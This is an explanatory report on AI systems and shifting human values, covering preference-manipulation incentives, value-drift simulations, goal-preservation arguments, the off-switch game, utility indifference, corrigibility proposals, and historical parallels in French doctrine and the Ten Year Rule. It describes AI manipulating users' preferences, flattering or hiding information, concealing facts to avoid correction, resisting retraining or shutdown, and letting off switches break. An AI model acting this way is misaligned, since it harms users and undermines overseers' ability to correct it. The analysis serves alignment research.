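An ordinary Markov decision process is the special case with only one θ. With several, the system's actions can change the person, and each version of the person can score any step, including steps taken while the person is a different version. For example, a sober person can object to what they would ask for when drunk. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function.

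Their main example is Bob, who becomes a conspiracy theorist if an AI system shows him conspiracy theories and returns to his original views if it stops. The original Bob rates each step 10 without conspiracy theories and −100 with them. The converted Bob rates each step −100 without them and 100 with them. The table shows the total ratings over three steps, starting with the original Bob.

| Policy | Judged by Bob as he was at the start | Judged by Bob as he is at each step | Judged by Bob as he is at the end |
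|---|---|---|---|
| Never show conspiracy theories | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Always show them | −300 | 100 | 300 |

When Bob judges each step as it happens, converting him scores -100 at the first step and 100 at every later one. Over two steps, that totals 0, while leaving him alone totals 20, so the system doesn't convert him. Over three steps, it does. When only the final Bob judges, converting him scores higher than leaving him alone even over a single step, because he has already changed before he judges.

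A system judged by future preferences can raise its score either by doing what people want or by changing what they want, and its objective does not distinguish between the two. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this for a person whose reward function changes irreversibly from one to another. If each step is judged by the reward function the person has at that time, and the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it ever could before, then a system that plans far enough ahead does best by influencing the person.

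A shorter planning horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait gets more clicks today but loses the user's trust later, so a recommendation system that considers only the next click will choose it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

### Whose judgement should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment. The table's third column gives the best policy, assuming Bob starts with his original views and the system plans at least three steps ahead, except under myopic reward.

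| Notion of alignment | Whose judgement counts | Does the system convert Bob? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Yes | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Yes | Ignores everything the person wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | No | Can stop people from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | No | Cannot aim for anything better than that |
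| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how they change | No | May leave the system little it can do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | No | Allows clickbait and weakens the system |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | The designer has to know which version is right |
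| ParetoUD | Every version of the person | No | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD, one of the paper's proposals, allows a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as having no AI system. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that cannot be made better for one version without becoming worse for another. For Bob, the only such policy is to do nothing.

Existing methods roughly match some of these notions. Training a recommendation system on clicks is close to optimizing real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's current state. Learning from people's comparisons, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when used for language models, is closer to optimizing final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore earn a better rating by flattering its readers or hiding information from them.

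Using the initial preferences can cause what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in, even though it seems safer. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when engineers record his preferences, the system keeps him one, and if he recovers, it converts him again. Asking him again every year may not help, because the system will have kept him a conspiracy theorist and he will say he wants to remain one. Serving initial preferences can also make people miserable. In another of the paper's examples, Derek longs to be a poet, and his assistant can motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

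Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. She does not want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once it has, she is glad and wants more nudges. Her case has exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would side with the original Bob and the nudged Diana, but no general rule based only on the numbers can do both.

One reply is that Bob's scores must be wrong, since a Bob who dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist would have scored it far below −100. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to match, and the conflict between the two sets of scores would never be resolved. They doubt that any objective will resolve all such cases, but they are not entirely pessimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change even though they have no theory of how to do it.

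### A model of drifting values

An assistant can also slow change in people's values without gaining anything from it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models a society in which everyone has a personal assistant that both learns and influences their values. There is some evidence for such influence. In one experiment the paper cites, short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

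The model represents a set of values as a point in space. Let u be the user's values, m the assistant's estimate of them, and e the values that would serve the user best in present conditions. At each step, the assistant moves its estimate part of the way towards the user:

m(t+1) = m(t) + λ · (u(t) − m(t))

Here λ is the assistant's learning rate. Several forces act on the user:

u(t+1) = u(t) + α · (m(t) − u(t)) + w · (e(t) − u(t)) + c · (n(t) − u(t)) + noise

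The first force is the assistant's influence, with a strength of α, and it pulls users towards what the assistant believes their values to be. The second, with a strength of w, is what users learn from experience. The third pulls them towards n, the average values of their social contacts, and the noise stands for their own exploration. The best values also move:

e(t+1) = e(t) + a small step in a random direction

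Some simulations also include occasional large shocks. The small steps represent gradual changes such as an ageing population, and the shocks represent events such as a technological breakthrough or an ecological crisis.

By default, the simulations had 1,000 user-assistant pairs and ran for 10,000 steps. The space had 60 dimensions, 40 for values relevant to the whole society and 20 for the values of particular communities. A pair did better when the user's values and the assistant's estimate of them were closer to the best values. By default, α and λ were 0.1, w and c were 0.05, and the size of each small step was 0.002.

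To test recovery, Tomašev and colleagues suddenly moved the best values by 0.8 and counted the steps until average well-being returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer when the assistants had more influence. It slowed sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1, where assistants with outdated estimates strongly influenced their users. Faster learning removed much of the delay.

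### How far behind users fall

If the best values move at a constant speed v in one direction, the user and the assistant eventually follow at the same speed, each some distance behind. The assistant moves by λ(u − m) per step, and this must equal v, so the gap between user and assistant is

u − m = v/λ

The user's movement must also equal v. Leaving out noise and social influence,

α(m − u) + w(e − u) = v

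Substituting −v/λ for m − u and solving for the user's lag gives

e − u = v(α + λ) / (λw)

The table applies this to v = 0.002 and w = 0.05. The last column gives the time users need to close half the gap after a single sudden change. The paper does not include these times, but they follow from its equations.

| AI influence (α) | AI learning rate (λ) | User's lag | Gap between user and assistant | Steps to close half the gap |
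|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 27 |

At the default settings, the assistant doubles the user's lag, and at α = 0.5 it multiplies the lag by six. An assistant with the same influence that learns five times as fast brings the lag back to 0.08. The effect depends on the ratio of the assistant's influence (α) to its learning rate (λ), because an assistant that keeps up with the user's values does little to pull the user back toward old ones.

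How much this matters depends on how fast the world changes. Under steady drift, a pair's well-being is about 0.98 when α is 0.1 and about 0.87 when α is 0.5, on the paper's scale where 1 is the best possible. The formula assumes that the best values keep moving in one direction. In the default simulation, they move in a random direction at each step, so most of the movement cancels out, and the typical lag without AI influence or noise would be only about 0.006 instead of 0.04.

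Sudden changes are more serious. Tomašev and colleagues shifted the best values by 1.5 and followed two groups for the next 120 steps. The group with α at 0.1 soon recovered, while the group with α at 0.5 stayed far from the best values, which they describe as a trap. But a longer run would probably have shown a slow recovery. The equations imply that, with λ at 0.1, the second group's gap would have shrunk to about 0.55 by the end of the 120 steps, and the paper proves that such gaps always fade if nothing else changes. The equations therefore describe a long delay rather than the permanent lock-in that some people fear from advanced AI.

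### Why users keep trusting an outdated assistant

In the model, people use their assistant less the further its estimate is from their own values. The probability of use is exp(−γ · d²), where d is the distance between u and m, and γ is 5 by default. Users judge the assistant by how closely it matches their own values, not by what would serve them best.

Under steady drift, the gap d equals v/λ, so it does not depend on the assistant's influence, α. At any level of influence, the gap is 0.02 and users rely on the assistant 99.8% of the time. Greater influence makes the user and the assistant more outdated by the same amount, so the user sees nothing wrong. Tomašev and colleagues call this the trust trap.

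After the shift of 1.5, the equations imply that use falls to about 70% in the group with weak AI influence, because those users change their minds faster than their assistants can follow. In the group with strong influence, use never falls below about 94%. A drop in use can warn that an assistant no longer matches its user, but this warning is weakest for the strongly influenced users, who need it most. Flattery can weaken it further by making the assistant seem closer to its user than it is.

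A user's lag also grows if they learn about the world through the assistant. At the default settings, it rises from 0.08 to 0.18 when half of what the user learns from experience is filtered through the assistant's outdated picture of them. If institutions follow public opinion, the whole society changes more slowly. In a version of the model where institutions respond to people's values as quickly as people learn from experience, society changes at half its natural speed without AI influence and at one-seventh of its natural speed when α is 0.5.

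### What the model assumes

The main result, that more influence is always worse under steady drift, is close to an assumption. In the equations, influence only pulls users towards their own past, while experience always pulls them towards something better. If the surrounding society were turning against human rights, people who went along with it would count as well adapted in the model. An assistant that reminded them of their earlier values might be helping them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that they make no prescriptive ethical claims and that resisting social change can be a moral necessity.

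The model also assumes that each community has a best set of values at each moment. Anyone who shares Berlin's view that some values have no common scale would reject this, and so would people who belong to two communities with conflicting demands. An extension of the model lets people belong to several communities at once, but it still assumes a single best set of values for each community.

The paper's name for α, "alignment strength", is misleading. An assistant that faithfully carried out every request without swaying its user would be well aligned by most definitions, yet its α would be zero. According to a footnote, the usage may not be standard, and α could be seen as a type of AI influence. The paper's warning about "static alignment" is therefore best understood as a warning about persuasive assistants with an outdated understanding of their users.

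Real assistants also follow values that their developers chose. In another extension, the assistant's estimate is a mixture of its user's values and a fixed set of principles, and every user's values are then drawn towards those principles. If the assistant's estimate moves towards both at a rate of 0.1 and the other settings keep their defaults, the values of a user without social contacts settle halfway between the developer's principles and the values that would suit that user best. The pull towards the principles continues even after the world stops changing.

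Tomašev and colleagues propose that an assistant should reduce its influence and learn faster when its user's values do not fit the world. In a simulation, reducing influence alone was not enough, because the assistant's old estimate of the user's values pulled the user back once its influence returned. Doing both worked, but the simulated assistant knew how far its user was from the best values. A real assistant would have to estimate this distance, and if it knew which values were best, it would have little need to learn them from its user. Learning faster without that knowledge is more practical, though Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid adjustment could make the system swing back and forth.

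### Learning from how values have changed

If values change in regular ways, a system might learn the pattern from history. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a test of this from 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. For each of nine centuries, they trained two language models of different sizes to stand in for the people of the time and measured the models' values on 19 dimensions with questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews.

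An AI system then moves through the centuries, learning from the preferences of each. In the Follow challenge, it has to match the values of the current century. In Predict, it scores more for matching the values of later centuries. In Coevolve, the simulated people also learn from the AI system, and the score depends on how close their values come to those of later centuries.

Qiu and colleagues compared simple retraining in each century with forecasting, which extends past changes into the future and trains the system on the result. They combined each approach with RLHF and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on people's comparisons without first learning a reward function. The table gives the best score for each combination; higher is better.

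| Method | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining in each century | 4.3 | 7.0 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Straight-line forecast, one century ahead | 6.2 | 6.9 | 27.2 | 31.3 |
| Curved forecast, two centuries ahead | 6.8 | 6.7 | 29.5 | 30.1 |

Forecasting helped with RLHF, but the best results came from DPO with simple retraining, even in the challenge that rewards prediction. In Coevolve, the best forecasting result was 39.0 and the best retraining result was 38.6. Some runs failed completely because training destroyed the model's ability to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory, so the evidence for either approach is weak.

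The historical models are also imperfect stand-ins. Each began as Llama 3, which had already learned from recent text, and Qiu and colleagues found that the models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited degree. Nearly all the documents are in English. The scoring for Predict and Coevolve treats later values as better, and Tomašev and colleagues make the same assumption about fitting the environment. That assumption would have worked well for the abolition of slavery, but scoring based on it can't detect when values get worse.

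Some newer models are trained only on old text, such as text from before 1930. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) proposes using them to study how people used to think. It also reports an experiment in which 240 participants overestimated the moral values of people in the past, so memory and common belief are a poor substitute for records.

Surveys provide better records for recent decades. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) compared four language models with the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world similar questions since the last century. They used results from 40 countries between about 1999 and 2023 to place each country on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression.

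When asked about a country with no year given, the models gave answers fairly close to its latest survey result. But their answers often matched an earlier survey better, and that survey was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest, depending on the model. Adding the year to the question made almost no difference. In the ten countries whose results had moved in a clear direction, the models typically reproduced between 45% and 68% of the movement. They also showed changes in countries that had hardly changed.

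The models did worst when a country's values had reversed direction. Six countries had clearly done so, which gave the models 24 chances to reproduce a reversal, and they succeeded in four. For Zimbabwe, Claude Opus 4.8 reversed direction at the right time but reproduced only 19% of the size of the change. These tests measure models' knowledge of people's values, not which values the models act on. Still, a developer who used a model's own knowledge to update its objective would be relying on an estimate of people's values that is several years old and too smooth.

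Fresh surveys would give a better target, but Cai and colleagues point out that repeatedly retraining a system can gradually overwrite behaviour the developers wanted to keep. Most existing remedies protect a model's abilities in general and don't prioritise what it has learned about safety.

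## Why institutions and AI agents resist revising their objectives

People and AI agents may have reasons to keep following an objective even when someone knows it is out of date. Political scientists have studied this problem closely in armies, whose doctrines shape training and equipment for years before a war tests them.

### Three explanations of why armies change late

*The Sources of Military Doctrine* (Posen, 1984) compares France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. As summarised in *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime* (Gallo, 2018), Posen argues that an army left to itself tends to keep its doctrine, because large organisations avoid uncertainty and a new doctrine creates a lot of it. When foreign threats grow, civilian leaders become alarmed and intervene. They need the help of a "military maverick", an officer who has the expertise they lack and is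 willing to break with colleagues. Posen attributes Britain's air defence system and Germany's Blitzkrieg to intervention of this kind, and France's defensive doctrine to the lack of it.

Gallo objects that armies often change without outside pressure. The US Army adopted five new doctrines between 1945 and 2001, only one of them in wartime, and Gallo concludes that civilian intervention was neither necessary nor sufficient for doctrinal change. But two of the five, including the counterinsurgency doctrine of the 1960s, changed the army's principles more than its practice, so an army can still resist a doctrine after formally adopting it.

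Stephen Rosen looks for the source of change inside the armed services. Griffin (2017) explains in *Military Innovation Studies* that Rosen thinks innovation succeeds when one group of officers wins an argument with the others over "a new theory of victory", an account of how to win the next war. According to Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026), Rosen sees innovation as mainly a peacetime activity that often takes decades. Senior officers have to protect mavericks and give them a path to promotion, or the army will lose their new ideas when they leave.

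Elizabeth Kier, in a chapter of *The Culture of National Security* (Katzenstein, 1996), puts more weight on domestic politics and on what officers believe about war. Civilians set limits on the army, usually with domestic power in mind. Officers then choose a doctrine they think is possible within those limits, so two armies under the same law could choose different doctrines.

### French doctrine between the wars

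The French army is a good test of these theories because its leaders knew who the enemy would be and had twenty years to prepare. In the 1920s, French war plans called for a rapid advance into Germany. An official report argued that only an offensive could make up for France's smaller population and weaker industry. From 1929, the plans were defensive. French leaders now concluded from the same weakness that France should hold off the first German attack and wait for its allies. The army prepared for what it called the methodical battle, in which every unit kept to a strict timetable.

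Kier uses the date of this change against Posen. In 1929, Hitler was not yet in power and Germany had hardly any army, so a growing German threat cannot explain it. Posen also argues that France chose defence to avoid looking aggressive and so win British support. Kier finds no evidence that this concerned French leaders. They had already annoyed Britain by occupying the Ruhr, and their war plans deliberately drew the Germans into Belgium, where they would threaten Britain as well. When the threat did grow in the 1930s, French civilians mostly left doctrine to the generals. (British civilians, for their part, had kept the Ten Year Rule in force until 1932.)

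Kier's explanation begins with a 1928 French law that cut conscription to one year. The left feared that long-serving soldiers would follow their officers against the republic, while the right wanted such soldiers to keep order at home. The army opposed the law but carried it out. Its officers believed that only professional soldiers could carry out an offensive, so with one-year conscripts they saw defense as their only option.

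The army itself repeatedly linked the new doctrine to the shorter service. This is good evidence, although the army disliked the law and so had a motive to blame it. Kier answers that the officers had held the same belief before 1914, when it harmed them. They dismissed intelligence that Germany would put young and reserve troops in the front line, and they underestimated the German attack by at least 680,000 men. Not everyone shared the belief. At the Versailles negotiations, France wanted to limit Germany to a conscript army because it thought conscripts less dangerous than professionals. Britain held the opposite view and wanted to limit Germany to a professional army. But Kier's comparison with Germany does not prove that France could have attacked with its new conscripts, because German infantrymen before 1914 had served for two years.

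In the 1930s, the French officer Charles de Gaulle proposed adding seven armoured divisions of 100,000 professionals on six-year terms. Politicians on the left feared the force would one day march on Paris, and the high command feared it would drain the conscript army of its professional officers. De Gaulle asked a politician, Paul Reynaud, for help, which scandalised his colleagues, and in 1937 the high command dropped him from the promotion list.

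According to Posen's theory, de Gaulle's alliance with a politician should have made change more likely, but it turned people against his idea. His treatment fits Rosen's theory better, since he had no senior protector and no secure career. But Rosen's theory does not explain why the army had given up its offensive plans. Kier's account explains both events. It also explains why de Gaulle never proposed an offensive with conscripts, which parliament might have accepted more readily. He shared the army's belief that only professionals could carry out an offensive.

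### Was the doctrine reasonable?

Some historians think the French doctrine suited France well enough. Kiesling (2010), in *Strategic Thinking*, began her research assuming that bad strategy came from incompetence or bad institutions, but came to think that countries may make bad choices because they have no better ones. She had argued in an earlier book that the French had good reason to trust their doctrine and army. That army relied on short-service conscripts and badly prepared reservists, who could carry out a rigid plan more easily than an improvised one. Much of France's industry was also dangerously close to the eastern border, as History of War's review of *The Seeds of Disaster* notes, so France could not risk giving ground.

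In *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940* (2000), Porch disputes Kier's view that doctrine caused the defeat and attributes the defeat instead to France and Britain's failure to carry out their doctrines effectively. In May 1940, the main French and British armies advanced into Belgium, where the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, expected the main attack. As Porch recounts, the Germans came through the Ardennes forest instead, broke the French line near Sedan and swept west to surround the armies in Belgium. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Were the French Really Doomed to Defeat in 1940?*, French forces won a tactical victory at Gembloux in Belgium on May 15 and 16 but could not exploit it because the front had already broken at Sedan. The army could therefore fight well where it expected to fight, but a more flexible doctrine might still have helped it recover from the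 surprise.

The French army should not have been completely surprised when German armour attacked through the Ardennes in 1940. In 1938, General Prételat, who commanded the sector around Sedan, ran a map exercise of such an attack. His front collapsed, and the Germans crossed the Meuse after 60 hours, within three hours of the time they took in 1940. His report asked Paris for one more infantry division, artillery ammunition, medical units and a company to deal with poison gas.

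Kiesling doubts that better intelligence would have changed much. She thinks French commanders could consider only the German actions they were able to respond to, and that they avoided problems they could not solve. She also describes a "tyranny of the mundane", in which the daily work of running an army leaves officers little energy for thinking about a distant war, and they are more likely to get into trouble over dirty equipment than over a mistaken theory of the next war.

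This account convincingly explains how sensible people keep an outdated doctrine, but it weakens the claim that France had no better option. Parliament would not pass the law needed to rebuild the army around professionals, but keeping a reserve behind Sedan required only an order. In the spring of 1940, Gamelin instead moved his reserves to the far left of the line. The doctrine may have been a reasonable choice in 1929. The 1938 exercise gave the army reason to reconsider at least the parts it could change, but no procedure required anyone to do so.

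### The argument that an agent will protect its goal

An AI agent might resist having its objective revised even though it has no career to protect or routine to follow. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system that pursues a goal will usually try to keep that goal unchanged. In his example, an agent that loves books would reject a change that made it enjoy burning them, because it judges the change by its present goal. Nick Bostrom called this tendency goal-content integrity in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It applies only to final goals, since an agent has reason to give up a means when it finds a better one.

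The building firm's manager illustrates this for a once-correct objective. When land is scarce, the old pay scheme scores an empty plot at 1 a month and building at about 0.21, so a correction that sends the manager back to building lowers that score by nearly 0.8 a month for as long as the firm lasts. A program in the manager's place that predicted this correction would have a reason to hide the empty plot from the owner, even if it had no aim of avoiding shutdown or opposing the owner.

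The argument assumes that the agent chooses its actions for their long-term effects and judges those effects by a goal it already has. It also assumes that the agent knows people may change that goal and has some way of influencing whether they do. KataGo, a Go program, has a fixed objective but has never resisted retraining, because it can only choose where to place a stone. Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions even when these assumptions hold. An agent might adopt a new goal to make a threat or promise believable, much as a firm's owner gets a manager to care about sales. It might also have preferences about its own goals, like a person who wants to become more patient.

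In experiments up to 2026, some language models sometimes acted to avoid retraining or shutdown. The settings were artificial, and how often the models did this varied widely with the model and its instructions.

### Whether real systems have fixed goals

*why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (nostalgebraist, 2022) questions the premise that an advanced AI system would have a single lasting goal. The essay describes the usual picture as a wrapper around the system's useful abilities, such as proving theorems or guessing what people are thinking. These abilities serve a final goal, and nothing learned inside the wrapper can change that goal. Humans don't seem to work this way, since their goals change over a lifetime, often with their approval. They also became far more capable than other apes without a wrapper, which the essay presents as a reason to doubt that training would give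 a machine one.

A capable agent may not keep changeable goals for long. For example, if an agent wants to save money on weekdays and spend it at weekends, its weekday and weekend selves undo each other's work, so both would gain from agreeing on a permanent compromise. Another argument is that even an agent whose goals keep shifting has uses for money, computing power and freedom from interference, and could resist control to get or keep them. Sceptics reply that a system trained in many situations may acquire many values, each of which applies in some of them. It may even look for new values when the old ones give no guidance, as people do when they take up moral philosophy.

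*The alignment stability problem* (2023) takes a position between the two. It accepts that a sufficiently intelligent agent that plans by consequences will try to keep its goals, which helps if the goals are good. But it argues that a system that balances many goals and keeps learning after release is likely to change its understanding of what those goals mean. The essay offers people who gain or lose a religion as a somewhat reassuring example, since most still want to help others and change only their beliefs about how to do it. It argues that this stability probably would not survive much longer lives or an ability to rewrite one's own mind.

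Nobody has shown whether training for competence also tends to produce fixed goals. An agent with a fixed goal might resist correction, while an agent without one would probably be easier to correct but could also drift from an objective that was still right.

### The off-switch game

If certainty about a goal gives an agent a reason to resist, uncertainty might give it a reason to cooperate. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who also worked on inverse reward design, studied this idea with Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). An agent is considering some act and has three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The act is worth U to the person, and the agent wants whatever the person wants but does not know U. Switching off is worth 0. If the person knows U and judges correctly, they allow the act when U is positive and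 stop it when U is negative. The expected values are

acting at once = E[U]

switching off = 0

deferring = E[max(U, 0)]

Deferring is never worse than the other two options, because the person blocks the bad outcomes and lets the good ones through.

Suppose the act is worth +3 with probability 0.7 and −4 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 · 3 − 0.3 · 4 = 0.9. Deferring is worth 0.7 · 3 = 2.1, because the person prevents the loss. If the person makes the wrong decision in a share e of cases, whether the act is good or bad, the value of deferring becomes

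0.7 · 3 · (1 − e) − 0.3 · 4 · e = 2.1 − 3.3e

This is greater than 0.9 when e is below 12/33, or about 36%, so an agent this uncertain should defer even to a rather poor judge. The table shows what happens as the agent becomes surer that the act is good.

| Agent's probability that the act is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring is better if the person errs in less than |
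|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 36% of cases |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 13% of cases |
| 0.99 | 2.93 | 2.97 | 1.3% of cases |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | never better |

An agent that is certain gains nothing by deferring, and it expects to lose if the person ever makes a mistake.

This is a serious weakness when circumstances change, because a good record makes an agent more confident. Suppose that years of success have convinced it that the act is good with probability 0.99, and that the person errs in 5% of cases. The agent calculates that asking is not worthwhile, so it stops. Then conditions change and the true probability falls to 0.7. The person could tell the agent that something has changed, but it goes on acting without asking and earns 0.9 on average, when deferring would have earned about 1.94.

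Designers cannot simply tell the agent to stay uncertain, because learning from evidence is supposed to reduce uncertainty. Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once an agent has learned everything it can from people, its remaining uncertainty gives it no reason to let them decide. Ryan Carey also pointed out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that if designers make a mistake in the agent's model of what people might want, the agent can become confident in the wrong objective and stop deferring.

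The original off-switch game also assumes that the person knows at least as much as the agent. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption and found that even an agent helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes avoid being switched off, because it may have seen something the person has not. Surprisingly, letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the agent defer less often.

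### Indifference and corrigibility

A different approach is to make the agent accept correction whatever it believes. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong describe such an agent in *Corrigibility* (2015). A corrigible agent tolerates attempts to change it or shut it down, and preferably helps with them. It does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports them, and it makes sure its programmers can still correct it after it modifies itself or builds other systems.

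Their paper examines a method called utility indifference, which Armstrong had proposed earlier. It adds a correction to the agent's score so that revision neither helps nor harms the agent by its own reckoning:

score = old objective, if nobody revises it

score = new objective + c, if somebody does

The designers choose c, the number of points added to the agent's score if its objective is revised, so that the agent expects the same score with or without a revision. For example, if the agent expects 100 points under the old objective and 30 under the new one, c is 70. The agent then expects 100 points either way and has no reason to try to prevent a revision.

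But the agent also has no reason to keep revision possible. If maintaining the off switch lowers its score by one point, it does better to let the switch break. If it can work faster by building a second program without a switch, it loses no points for doing so. It also plans as though its objective will never be revised, so it may sign a ten-year contract that makes sense only under the old objective.

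The correction can even give the agent a reason to cause revisions. Suppose a project is equally likely to earn 100 points or nothing, so the agent expects 50. If the agent can arrange for people to revise its objective whenever the project fails, the objective stays unrevised only when the project succeeds. The expected score without revision is then 100, and the correction raises the score with revision to 100 as well. The agent now expects 100 points instead of 50, although the project is no more likely to succeed.

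Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal yet met all their requirements. More recent work offers stronger guarantees, but only for particular models of the problem. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the switch available, telling the truth, limiting side effects, and doing the task itself. The reward for the task is capped, so no amount of success at it can outweigh the other objectives. This addresses the neglected switch because the agent now values the switch directly. Nayebi proves that such an agent defers in an off-switch game where the person has limited information, and that the probability of violations stays limited when the agent makes small errors in learning the objectives. Another theorem shows that no general procedure can determine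 whether an arbitrary agent will ever stop being corrigible after someone has tampered with it. The positive results assume that engineers can give a system these five objectives with reasonable accuracy and keep them in order, which is the hardest part with today's training methods.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such an agent might prefer earning more money to less over a given period, but would have no preference about how long it runs. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent would ignore the chances of an earlier or later shutdown when planning. This helps people stop an agent whose objective has become harmful. It helps less if they want to correct the agent and keep it running, unless the agent treats correction as a kind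 of shutdown.

Anthropic took a less formal approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Anthropic asks the models to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight during the current period of AI development. They may disagree and may refuse to take part in something they object to, but they should not resist correction through deception or sabotage. Anthropic wants this priority not to depend on a model's doubts about its own judgement. If training succeeds, which a written request cannot guarantee, the model will accept correction even when it is certain of its judgement, whereas the agent in the off-switch game stops accepting correction once it is certain.

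### How far armies and agents are alike

An army and an agent with a fixed goal both tend to judge a new objective by the old one. French generals rejected the divisions de Gaulle proposed because creating them would weaken the conscript army, on which the existing doctrine relied. The generals also interpreted warnings to fit what they were already doing. Prételat's exercise, for example, led to a request for one more division. Claude Mythos 5 similarly explained away the signs that its cybersecurity exercise had reached real companies.

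The causes of resistance are less alike. Omohundro's agent resists because it foresees that a revision would defeat its goal. Most French officers resisted because they disliked uncertainty, worried about their careers and were busy with daily work. Probably few of them valued the methodical battle for its own sake, and the army carried out the law of 1928 despite having opposed it. Ministers can change incentives and careers, but neither change would have much effect on an agent that wants its goal to survive.

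An army also contains people who disagree. Porch describes a French military so divided by rivalries between and within the services that it struggled to agree on any coherent plan. Such quarrels are harmful, but they also keep alternatives alive. De Gaulle, for example, could write a book proposing one and find a politician to read it. A thousand copies of one AI model may include no such dissenter. If they share an outdated objective, they are likely to share the same reasons for keeping it.

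Engineers, however, have powers over a program that no minister has over an army. They can save a copy before changing anything, put the program through the same situation hundreds of times with one detail altered, and retrain it without first persuading it. French ministers could shorten conscripts' service by law, but they could not remove the officers' belief that conscripts were unable to attack. Engineers keep these powers only while the program cannot or will not interfere, so they need to test whether it accepts correction before giving it control over its own training or the systems that monitor it.

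## The Ten Year Rule in British defence planning, 1919 to 1932

From 1919, the British government based its defence budget on the assumption that no major war would come for ten years, known as the Ten Year Rule. The French army had no procedure that obliged anyone to reconsider its doctrine, but from July 1928 a British committee had to review the rule every year, and a named official had to remind the Prime Minister when the review was due. The rule lasted until March 1932, about seven and a half years before the Second World War began.

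### Why the assumption was reasonable in 1919

On August 15, 1919, nine months after the fighting in the First World War ended, the War Cabinet told the army, navy and air force to plan their spending as if the British Empire would fight no great war in the next ten years and would need no expeditionary force for one. Germany had lost, Russia was in a civil war, and France was exhausted. Gibbs notes in *Grand Strategy*, a volume of the official history of the Second World War, that Germany was still potentially the most powerful nation in Europe. But the peace treaty had just limited its army to 100,000 men.

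The rule was a limit on spending as well as a forecast, because the government also needed to save money. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*, interest on the national debt cost more than £300 million a year for most of the 1920s, compared with about £20 million in 1913. David Lloyd George, the Prime Minister, told Parliament in August 1919 that the country had to pay its interest and pensions and should not cut education, which left armaments as the only place for large savings. Peden (2009) explains in *Retrenchment and rearmament, 1919–1939* that the rule was meant to help the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, get the cuts needed to balance the budget.

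The rule was correct as a forecast, since Britain's next great war began twenty years later, on September 3, 1939. Its early effect on spending is harder to see. *Interwar*, the opening chapter of a history of the British and Commonwealth armies, puts army spending at £974 million in 1918–19, £95 million in 1921–22 and £45 million in 1922–23. Most of this fall would have happened without the rule, because the army was sending home the millions of men who had fought the war. Ferris (1987) argued in *Treasury Control, the Ten Year Rule and British Service Policies, 1919-1924* that the rule had little influence on the services' policies before 1924 and that the Treasury could not cut their budgets at will in those years.

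### The three clauses of 1928

In 1928, Winston Churchill was Chancellor and was arguing with the navy about its budget. He proposed that the Committee of Imperial Defence, in which ministers and service chiefs met to advise the Cabinet, should decide what assumptions would govern preparations for war. The Cabinet agreed, as the British Cabinet's *The Basis of Navy Estimates* records. The Committee met on July 5, and the British Cabinet's *The Basis of Service Estimates* (1928) sets out its three recommendations:

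1. In preparing their estimates, the services should assume that "at any given date there will be no major war for ten years".
2. The Committee should review this assumption every year before the services draw up their estimates, and no later than June. Its secretary must remind the Prime Minister and take instructions about putting the subject on the agenda.
3. Every government department in Britain has a duty to ask for a review at any other time if it thinks that changed circumstances make the assumption doubtful. The governments of the Dominions, such as Canada and Australia, have a right to ask for one.

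The formula stayed in force until March 1932, according to *Introductory*, the first chapter of the official history of British war production.

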